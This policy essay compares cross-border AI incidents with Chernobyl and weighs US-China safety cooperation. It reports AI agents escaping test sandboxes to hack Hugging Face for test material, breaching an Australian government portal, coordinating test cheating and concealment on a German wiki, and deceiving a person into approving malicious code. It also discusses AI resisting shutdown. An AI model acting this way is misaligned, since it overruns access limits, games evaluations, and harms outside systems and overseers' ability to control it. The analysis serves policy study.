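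American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI systems, and both governments see AI as a source of economic and military power. Many of these systems now work as AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps. People in the debate most often warn that developers might lose control of a system that pursues aims they did not intend, or that terrorists might use a system to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Either danger could begin in one country and cause harm in another.

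### A danger that rivals already share

A government might be glad to see a rival's new fighter plane fail. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that no government gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They expect such a system to resist being shut down, because that would stop it achieving almost any aim. It could copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems or persuade people to leave it running. It could harm people without being hostile, just by using resources they needed.

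If they are right, the two powers would be exposed more evenly than the two blocs were in 1986. Rendall and colleagues conclude that a state with a reliable way of controlling AI should share that method, even with its rival. The least careful developer could cause a disaster for everyone, so each country is safer if all have it.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so exposure to its dangers is a forecast. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss the danger as science fiction, which was much harder to do with Chernobyl because its fallout contaminated milk.

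Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments could agree on what would be a catastrophe for both, though she does not expect them to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. Wagman is a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School who used to work on international efforts against money laundering. Her examples of shared catastrophes include AI that copies itself, escapes oversight or enables a catastrophic biological attack.

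She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which work to slow or pause when the signs appear. One sign would be AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. Others would be unusual increases in computing power and more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their own tests.

This is a form of desecuritization, but the technical dangers of AI are harder to separate from the wider rivalry than those of reactors were, because several of Wagman's warning signs also show who is ahead. Reporting a leaking reactor meant admitting a failure, but a government that reported that AI was doing most of its AI research would be revealing a success its rival might want to copy.

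### Research that rivals could do together

Some kinds of AI safety work are easier to separate from competition than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research. American and Chinese AI researchers already work together more than those of any other two countries, although their governments have cooperated much less. American AI safety researchers have worked with China more often than with any other foreign country since 2017, but they do most of their research without foreign co-authors.

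Bucknall and colleagues identified four risks in working with a rival:

- Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both safer and more useful.
- The rival may gain more than the country that shares its knowledge, and so catch up.
- The work may reveal other secrets. A study of how AI could attack a country's networks may require details of those networks.
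- The rival may sabotage the work, for instance by hiding a backdoor, or secret way in, in shared software.

The table gives an example of each area and the main difficulty they found.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, and a backdoor could let a state fake compliance |
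| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may shape the rules to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A partner may tamper with them or use them to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack | The tests may reveal secrets and ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Protocols mostly consist of what all sides already know, and verification checks a claim about a system, usually without improving the system. Evaluations are more sensitive because testers try to find the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the same instruction into some products. A rival that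 learned such a technique from a joint test could use it too.

The Early Notification Convention was a protocol, and its nearest equivalent in AI would be an agreement on what counts as an incident and whom to tell about it. A shared definition could help governments warn each other, but it would not make any AI system safer. Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, so the areas they judged easiest to cooperate on are not necessarily the ones that would prevent the most harm.

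Sharing safety technology directly has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

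Ding also studied failed attempts at nuclear safety cooperation with China, the Soviet Union and Russia. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports his finding that complexity and trust determined whether cooperation succeeded. When a technology is complicated, experts from both sides have to work closely together, so each side risks exposing sensitive information.

Rendall and colleagues cite the same devices as a precedent for sharing ways to control AI. Ding's findings suggest that the precedent may not apply well to AI. A government can explain the principle of a lock in a short briefing. A method for making a model behave reliably may be useless without details of how the developer trains its models, which are among the things companies most want to keep secret. Rivals are therefore more likely to start by sharing incident reports and general principles than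 working methods.

### Waiting for a disaster

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that nearly all the leading AI chief executives had admitted there was an enormous risk to humanity. One had told him privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell explained in an interview for Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the executive did not expect governments to step in before such a disaster, and thought it would be worse if they never did.

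Russell did not name the executive, and the remark is second-hand. It shows that at least one person running an AI company expects governments to act only after great harm, but he may be wrong. Even if he is right, governments might not act together, since each could regulate its own companies and blame the other's.

Russell himself opposes waiting for a disaster. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* reports that he told a conference in Singapore that after one, people would say "shut it down" and trillions of dollars of investment would go to waste. In *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, Landymore (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, thinks an AI catastrophe like Chernobyl is only a matter of time, but expecting a catastrophe does not mean expecting it to bring rivals together.

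The most developed argument that AI might give rival states the same shared interest comes from *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by Chatham House, a policy institute in London. The paper argues that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible under present conditions. The United States has many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to accept limits by treaty. China cannot accept outside inspection of its models' weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation and by giving opponents less time to block a decision.

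Wilkinson and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example, but their detailed evidence comes from three other crises. One was the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once. Specialists understood how the crisis spread, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies could respond. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the financial system, and agreed on tougher rules for how much capital banks must hold.

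WannaCry is closer to what an AI accident might look like. In May 2017 this malicious program, which locked files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but few international rules followed, because no institution had the authority or a plan ready. The crisis was also short, which may have eased the pressure on governments to negotiate. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, and a researcher halted the spread on the first evening by registering a web address.

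The third crisis, COVID-19, did far more harm, but Wilkinson and colleagues think disputes over its origin, a weak World Health Organization and competition for vaccines prevented a strong common response. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if people can easily understand what went wrong and it harms all the major powers equally. It also helps if the field already has respected experts and institutions.

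Chernobyl led to cooperation without meeting the condition of equal harm. Austria received heavy fallout and the United States almost none, yet both supported the reporting treaty. Equal harm may matter more when an agreement is expensive, as the banking rules were, than when it mainly requires governments to share information.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare agreements before a crisis. They point to an American-led proposal to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals, whose text was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. The IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 served a similar purpose after Chernobyl. But even a draft needs some agreement on the main duties, and Wilkinson and colleagues' own account of the deadlock suggests that this would be hard to get. Governments may find it easier to prepare ways of sharing information than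 limits on what companies can build.

### Too small or too large

Relying on the first disaster to change governments' minds also assumes that it will be about the right size. The Three Mile Island accident led only to voluntary guidelines, and the ruthenium cloud of 2017 led to no new rules. A first AI accident might similarly disrupt a few companies briefly, and each government might then fix the problems on its own.

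A disaster could also be too large to recover from. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop a system determined to escape human control only if they acted before it became superintelligent. Wagman likewise warns that once AI can copy itself and evade control, it may be too late to intervene.

Chernobyl fell between these extremes. It did great damage, but the large releases stopped after ten days and every government involved survived to negotiate. A long power failure caused by AI might also fall in that range. The strongest argument for a shared interest rests on a loss of control over AI, which probably falls outside it, so the disasters that threaten rivals most equally may not be the ones governments could learn from.

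Even a disaster of the right size might increase rivalry. In 2025 Just Security, an American website on law and national security, warned that a large AI accident could turn the public against the technology and let China overtake the United States. The article cited research linking the Three Mile Island accident to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants than before.

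Those figures can also support the opposite conclusion, because one country's accident hurt the nuclear industry in many others. The fear of a Chinese lead depends on the American public reacting much more strongly than the Chinese public. If customers everywhere lost confidence in AI, both countries' companies would suffer, as reactor builders did after 1986.

### Why AI may be different from a reactor

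In 1986 neither superpower expected to dominate the other by having safer reactors. But the leading AI developers might gain a decisive advantage, and some might have to slow down to make their systems safe. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump, who has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

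A state can therefore recognise the common danger and still take the risk. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can even increase the overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in the model. Reactor owners had less reason to take such risks, because they were not racing each other to a decisive prize.

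The rivalry may be less intense than American politicians suggest. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly relaxed its export controls on powerful chips. But they worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

Another difference is that AI accidents, at least ordinary ones, expose rival states unequally. A faulty AI system in American hospitals would hurt Americans first and might do no harm in China. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that unequal harm lets governments shift blame or claim a strategic advantage.

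However, each country's models are used well beyond its borders. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. American companies use them too. A serious fault in a popular Chinese model could therefore harm American businesses even if no AI escaped human control.

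Yang argues mainly against the common view that the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis is a model for AI. Nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, stay in known places and are controlled through a chain of command, while AI capabilities spread through many developers and users. He prefers an early-warning system for AI, as the comparison with a pathogen suggests. A disease can start almost anywhere, so health authorities need to watch for it in many places and share what they find quickly.

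The Swedish air filters of 1986 worked in much the same way, so Yang's argument weakens the missile comparison more than the Chernobyl one. It also supports the idea of a shared danger, since a pathogen can harm people in any country. But COVID-19 showed that a shared danger alone does not bring rivals together.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and collected the main objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably.

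Some of these objections are weaker when AI is compared with reactors rather than bombs, because the 1986 conventions dealt mainly with a civilian industry. The difficulty of detecting AI is a stronger objection to the comparison, because the international response to Chernobyl began when outsiders detected the fallout. The Soviet government also owned Chernobyl and could order its engineers to explain what had happened. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies hold most of the information about AI failures, so a government might be unable to warn its rival of an accident because it did not know about it.

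Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and that nuclear history contains failures as well as successes. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other and both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb.

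Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like and see the benefits of restraint. They are discussing vulnerability to deliberate attack rather than to accidents, but their account of the Baruch Plan applies to both. A safety agreement that froze the American lead would probably look to China like part of the competition.

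### When an accident looks like an attack

Nobody had reason to think the Soviet Union had sent radioactive iodine to Sweden on purpose, since nobody could have aimed the cloud. But an AI agent that broke into a foreign company's network by mistake could leave much the same traces as a hacker working for a government. The affected country would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether it was facing an accident, a crime or an attack.

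Rendall and colleagues worry that AI will increase the risk of miscalculation. In a crisis, officials might have to decide quickly from huge amounts of AI-generated data, and cyberattacks might already have weakened one side without its knowledge. An accident at such a moment could provoke retaliation before anyone had explained what happened.

This also gives rivals a reason to warn each other. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel for this purpose. A quick message could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government that had launched an attack would have good reason to call it an accident, so the message would help most if the other side could check it.

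### The price of giving up a lead

The earlier example of two countries sharing the cost of a safer reactor left out relative gains. Suppose country A is considering an AI safety measure with the same costs and benefits. It costs 1.2 billion dollars and reduces expected damage by 2 billion, half of it in A and half in its rival, B. If B pays half the cost, each country gains 0.4 billion.

Now suppose the measure also delays A's developers by several months. A's government values the lead it would lose at 0.9 billion, and B values its gain in position at the same amount. A would now lose 0.5 billion by accepting the deal, while B would gain 1.3 billion. Together they would still be 0.8 billion better off, so B could in theory pay A for the lost lead as well. But a government that considers its lead vital to national security is unlikely to sell it to the rival it fears.

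The trade-off looks better if B adopts the same measure and accepts the same delay, because neither country then gains an advantage over the other. The table shows the results in billions of dollars when each country pays for its own measure.

| Who adopts the measure | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −1.1 | +1.9 |
| Only B | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| Both | +0.8 | +0.8 |

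If both countries show restraint, each gets 0.8 billion, as in the reactor example, but cheating is much more tempting. In the reactor example, a country that let its neighbour upgrade alone gained only an extra 0.2 billion. Here, a country that cheats gains an extra 1.1 billion, and one that keeps its promise while the other cheats loses 1.1 billion.

Wagman describes this problem when she writes that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also holding back. To see how much confidence they would need in the example, suppose that a country that catches the other cheating abandons the deal in time, leaving both with nothing. Keeping the agreement earns 0.8 billion, and cheating undetected earns 1.9 billion. Cheating then pays unless the chance of getting caught is above about 58 per cent. With no lead at stake, a 20 per cent chance would be enough to deter cheating.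 If each government valued the lead at 10 billion, the chance would have to be above about 93 per cent.

Penalties lower the required chance of detection. If a cheat who was caught also lost 1 billion through trade sanctions, it would fall from 58 to about 38 per cent. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating easier to detect and more expensive. Because detection is needed, research on verification could matter so much, even though it does not by itself make an AI system safer.

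The delay must also affect both sides about equally. If B could use a pause to catch up, perhaps by stealing A's methods, A would still lose part of its lead. In this example, A would accept the pause only if it valued that loss at less than 0.8 billion. The leading country therefore has more reason to refuse an equal pause, while the other may suspect that the pause will keep it behind.

Some safety measures, such as warning another government about an incident or agreeing on what counts as one, take little time. Rivals still largely share an interest in these measures, as they did after Chernobyl, provided the warning does not reveal anything that would help the other side catch up. The 1986 conventions were agreements of this kind and required little of the states that joined. A pause in developing the most powerful systems would be closer to the expensive reactor closures that governments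 resisted for years.

### Reach, visibility, attribution and competition

Much of the disagreement about how far the harm from an AI accident would reach comes from people imagining different accidents. Rendall and colleagues are mainly concerned with a superintelligence that could harm everyone. Wilkinson and colleagues also consider frozen financial markets and failing power grids, which could hurt some countries much more than others. Someone who expects the first serious accident to be local can reasonably doubt that it would bring rivals together, without denying that a later one could threaten both sides.

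People also disagree about how much of an AI accident outsiders would see. Most AI systems run on privately owned computers that public authorities cannot inspect. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that outside groups could watch for unusual behaviour through the services that companies offer the public, much as financial regulators watch markets, but expect this to give only a partial view. If companies can keep accidents secret, AI accidents will resemble Kyshtym more than Chernobyl, and a reporting agreement will depend heavily on the honesty of those with the most to hide.

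Governments may disagree about the cause of damage that everyone can see. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations, and think safety institutes and intelligence services in allied countries could begin working together informally. But China might not accept a finding by American allies. Including experts from both sides would not guarantee agreement either, as the commission on the ruthenium cloud showed.

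How much a lead in AI is worth may be the hardest question to settle, because the answer depends on technology that does not yet exist. Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite think the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the world, while others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Officials who expect a brief lead could accept an agreement with a moderate chance of detecting cheating. Those who expect lasting dominance would want near-certain detection, which no verification system now available to the two governments could provide.

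## AI incidents that reached systems in other countries

In June 2026 an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website while looking up figures on medical spending. OpenAI had not asked it to break into anything. An AI accident in one country can therefore reach a government in another. But the cases known by early December 2026 did far less damage than Chernobyl, and none clearly crossed between the United States and China.

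### Four ways across a border

Harm from AI can cross a border in four main ways:

- An agent running in one country acts on a computer system in another.
- A person uses a foreign company's AI product to do damage.
- Someone copies a model and runs it in another country, where its developer cannot supervise it or switch it off.
- AI helps to start something that then spreads by itself, such as a disease, a malicious program or a financial panic.

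Harm that spreads by itself is the closest match to fallout. Nobody has to aim it, it can hurt people who have never used the technology, and the country where it began cannot recall it. It could also be worse than fallout, because it can grow. Iodine-131 halves every eight days, so about a thousandth is left after 80 days. If cases in an outbreak doubled every eight days, one case would become about a thousand in that time. In 2017, the WannaCry program spread through computer networks in much the same way. No AI accident publicly known by early December 2026 appears to have started anything like this.

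An AI agent acting abroad resembles fallout in that nobody intends the harm and the country that suffers it does not control the system at fault. But the agent reaches specific network addresses, while fallout came down wherever it rained. The agent is also easier to stop, because a company that notices its agents misbehaving can shut them down, whereas Chernobyl's core kept releasing radioactive material for ten days.

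Misuse is more like ordinary cross-border crime, because the police can look for a culprit. Copying a model is more like exporting a reactor design. Bulgaria's reactors at Kozloduy had the faults of their Soviet design, and their safety depended on how Bulgaria ran them. Inspectors could visit Kozloduy, but the developer of an openly published model may not know who has copies of it.

AI agents have acted on systems in other countries, and people have misused AI products made abroad. People also routinely run models from other countries. In July 2026, an American company used a Chinese model to defend itself against an American model.

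### Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models and data, announced that an unusually automated attack had hit its systems. It had already reported the attack to the local police, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

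OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold material about the test. What they found there helped them score higher. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July, so Hugging Face went public about a week after it began and OpenAI after 12 days.

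The breach drew attention around the world, but it is poor evidence that AI accidents cross borders. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, describes Hugging Face as an American company. Neither Sherman nor the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, says where the servers were, and some may have been abroad. Still, one American company's models had attacked another American company, so no foreign government had an obvious reason to complain.

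The Australian agency published its notice on 24 July and presented the incident as a lesson from another organisation's test. It stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally apply, and it described the risks of AI agents as well as their benefits for cyber defence. An OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government portal five weeks earlier, but OpenAI had not yet told the government when the notice was published.

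### The Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and publishes statistics on spending and other matters through a web portal. In November 2026 the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events.

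OpenAI had assigned an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and then turned to the Medicare portal.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
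| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness in the portal is real |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach |
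| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it in New York |

Albanese said the break-in happened on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Both dates can be right, because it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in. Its security team had a record of the breach by the 54th day at the latest, so the company waited at least 29 days after finding out. Soviet officials knew about the Chernobyl explosion within hours, and Moscow waited two and a half days to admit it. OpenAI, by contrast, may not have known what its agent had done for most of the summer.

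Delays in Australia then added another nine days. The email sat for more than 35 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and senior officials heard about it only after the agency had confirmed the problem. A reactor warning would have gone to one of the Early Notification Convention's round-the-clock contact points, but there was no equivalent for OpenAI's warning.

The intrusion did little damage. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way back in. Albanese also believed that it had not accessed personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). But investigators were still trying to find out which other government systems it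 had affected, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that there might be three.

The political reaction was much stronger than the damage alone would explain. Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Albanese was extremely concerned and thought the company had taken too long to tell Australia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

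Two months earlier, Australia had responded to the Hugging Face incident with a page of security advice. The contrast does not prove much, because a prime minister and a cyber agency have different jobs. But it fits the view that governments take a danger more seriously once it has reached them, as West Germany did when its own forests began to die.

### Ordinary questions and other governments' websites

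Albanese's announcement came within hours of a report by Transluce, a research lab that studies how to oversee AI. Cable and colleagues had searched the records of urlquery.net, a public service for checking web addresses. They found that agents had tried to break into three providers of public data in May and June: the University of New Mexico's digital library, a statistics site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Each attempt involved a few probes, and none appears to have worked. OpenAI confirmed all three cases, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026).

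The attempts on the Australian institute that appear in these records date from 20 and 21 June, a day or more after the Medicare break-in, so agents probably tried the institute more than once.

These agents were looking for facts and turned to hacking when they could not get them in the normal way, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. In March one agent tried increasingly roundabout methods of getting Thai drug-enforcement statistics. Cable and colleagues also found weaker evidence of searches for Thai government data in November 2025. They think the agents may have learned this behaviour over several rounds of training, but do not consider that proved.

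A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues reported failed attacks on the websites of the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026). On 17 June, agents sent the American site more than 200,000 requests, apparently to answer a test question about school counsellors and bullying. On the Canadian site, agents searched for records of divorces between 1905 and 1911, and 13 of their 899 requests carried some form of attack. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. They did not find agents obtaining anything that was not already public in the records of either set of requests.

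Most of Chernobyl's fallout landed in or fairly near the Soviet Union, but distance had little to do with which countries these agents reached. An agent connects to whichever servers seem likely to hold the answer, so an American company's agent working on a question about Australian medical spending reached a server in Australia. Agents could also reach any other country that puts information online, including countries with no AI industry.

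The list of countries is probably incomplete because the evidence comes from two public services with publicly searchable records, urlquery.net and a Portuguese web archive. Agents that used neither service would have left no trace there. These records also did not contain the successful break-in at Medicare, which OpenAI found in its own files.

### A German wiki as a message board

DseWiki, a German-language website about programming, was largely dormant until spring 2026, when OpenAI's agents began using it to exchange messages. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding their behaviour from people. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

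The independent researchers whom Nolan cites say the activity lasted about two months. Cable and colleagues give a shorter period, from 24 May to 22 June. In June the site's moderators started deleting pages, and one agent directed the others to a backup. The messages stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had looked at the site, which suggests that OpenAI staff had discovered the activity and shut the agents down. Similar traffic on urlquery.net collapsed the same day. But Cable and colleagues saw more of it as late as 16 September, so shutting down one group of agents may not have ended the problem.

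Anyone can edit the wiki, so the agents did not have to break in to use it. The known damage was a large amount of unwanted text, which moderators had to remove. In severity, the incident is closer to the harmless traces of ruthenium that European laboratories found in 2017 than to Chernobyl.

OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki until Reuters reported the case in early September, more than two months after the activity stopped. OpenAI then described the case as misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to do what people intend, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI, but would not say when the report arrived.

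### Claude, and a British test of American models

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also revealed in April 2026 that Mythos, a model it was using internally, had gained access to something it should not have. Booth writes that Anthropic found out when a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the model. On 9 September the company disclosed that a Claude model had mistakenly reached the open internet during a cybersecurity exercise. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that this was the fourth time this had happened.

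A model that reaches the open internet can try to enter a system in any country, but getting online does not by itself cause harm abroad. Anthropic's disclosures are therefore weaker evidence of cross-border accidents than the Medicare breach, where a foreign government found that an agent had accessed its files.

In another case, a foreign government was itself running both companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced AI, put agents through a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times, with internet access and some of the developers' safeguards deliberately turned off. In ten of the runs, it found a total of 19 actions it had not authorised, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that some of the agents' activity was aimed at real people and organisations.

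In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and created fake online identities to get a person to approve it. The institute found no real-world harm. Its staff had noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident in about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

If one of these agents had damaged a hospital's computers in France, it would not have been obvious which government should have warned the French government, because the developer was American and the operator was British. A fourth country might also have had a duty to warn it if the agent had been running in a data centre there. The 1986 convention mostly avoids this problem because a reactor stays in one place. A similar agreement on AI would have to settle which country counts as the source.

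### Mexico and deliberate misuse

The worst damage in these cases was deliberate. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government organisations with the help of two American products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises an investigation by the company Gambit Security. Gambit writes of a single attacker, although it earlier told the news site Dark Reading that a small group was probably responsible.

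The investigators recovered 1,088 of the attacker's instructions, which led AI to run 5,317 commands on the victims' systems. Claude Code produced and ran about three-quarters of the commands in the intrusion. The attacker also fed data from 305 government servers into GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 reports. According to Gambit, this let one person handle an amount of information that would normally need a team.

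Bloomberg reported the theft of Mexican tax and voter data in February, and Gambit published its full findings on 10 April. Dark Reading put the number of stolen identities at more than 195 million. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the figure probably includes duplicates or people who have died. Mexican authorities had not publicly confirmed the attack when Dark Reading published its report.

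Misuse and accident overlapped somewhat even here. In one episode that Dark Reading described, the attacker wanted to check some stolen login details, and the AI went on to look for further ways in. Gambit thought ordinary precautions, such as prompt software updates, would have limited what the attacker could do.

Misuse gives governments a different common interest than an accident does. Mexico needed the companies to recognise a criminal customer. Asking the United States to run its AI systems more carefully would not have protected Mexico, because the products were mostly doing what a customer told them to. Anthropic reportedly banned the accounts involved, but nobody could have done that if the attacker had been using a copied model on private computers.

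Dark Reading reported no clear link to a state in the Mexican case. If a similar attack happened between rival countries, the victim might still suspect the other government of sending the hackers or protecting them.

### The damage compared with Chernobyl

The table sets out how the main incidents began, how they came to light and what they did.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed it | Became public | Known damage |
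|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican agencies | Late December 2025 | Gambit Security | February 2026 | Theft of tax, voter and other personal records |
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Moderators, then outside researchers | Early September | More than 15,000 edits by agents |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September | Access to non-public files, no known loss of personal data |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | Hugging Face | 16 July | Break-in to internal systems and loss of test material |

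No account of these incidents reports a death or injury. Chernobyl, by contrast, caused thyroid cancers and left land and food contaminated for years. After the Medicare breach, Services Australia had to repair a statistics portal and find out what the agent had seen.

The Mexican theft was more serious, and some of its effects may last, because a government cannot take back copies of its citizens' tax records the way it can replace a password. But it was still only a theft of information. None of the accidental breaches cost nearly as much as WannaCry.

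These accidents did little actual harm, which alone would give governments little reason to negotiate. The alarm came mostly from what similar behaviour could do elsewhere. Booth points out that the consequences could have been much worse if the models had got into a hospital or a power grid. Three Mile Island caused similar alarm in 1979, though it led only to voluntary guidelines.

Of the countries affected, Australia, Canada and Germany are military allies of the United States, and Mexico is one of its largest trading partners. The incidents resemble the Windscale fire in this way, since its fallout drifted over countries friendly to Britain. An ally can complain to an American company or to officials it already works with, and it has little reason to think the United States was attacking it. The Australian case is therefore weak evidence of how a rival would react to the same intrusion.

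### Between the United States and China

No publicly documented case appears to involve an AI agent in the United States accidentally breaking into a system in China, or the reverse. The closest examples each lack at least one of these elements.

Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, a mapping service owned by its Chinese competitor Alibaba. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) found that most attempts failed but that some agents got around Amap's protections. Many of the agents' questions were trivial, such as which entrance to a zoo most people navigate to. Tencent had sent out the agents to evaluate their abilities, according to *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

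This closely resembles OpenAI's cases. In both countries, developers gave agents ordinary questions, and the agents tried to get past barriers to find the answers. Eicher and colleagues conclude that the problem is not unique to Tencent. American and Chinese engineers could therefore learn from each other's failures, as reactor operators from both blocs did after 1986. But sharing an engineering problem does not necessarily expose the two countries to each other's accidents, just as two countries can have the same reactor fault and be too far apart to contaminate each other.

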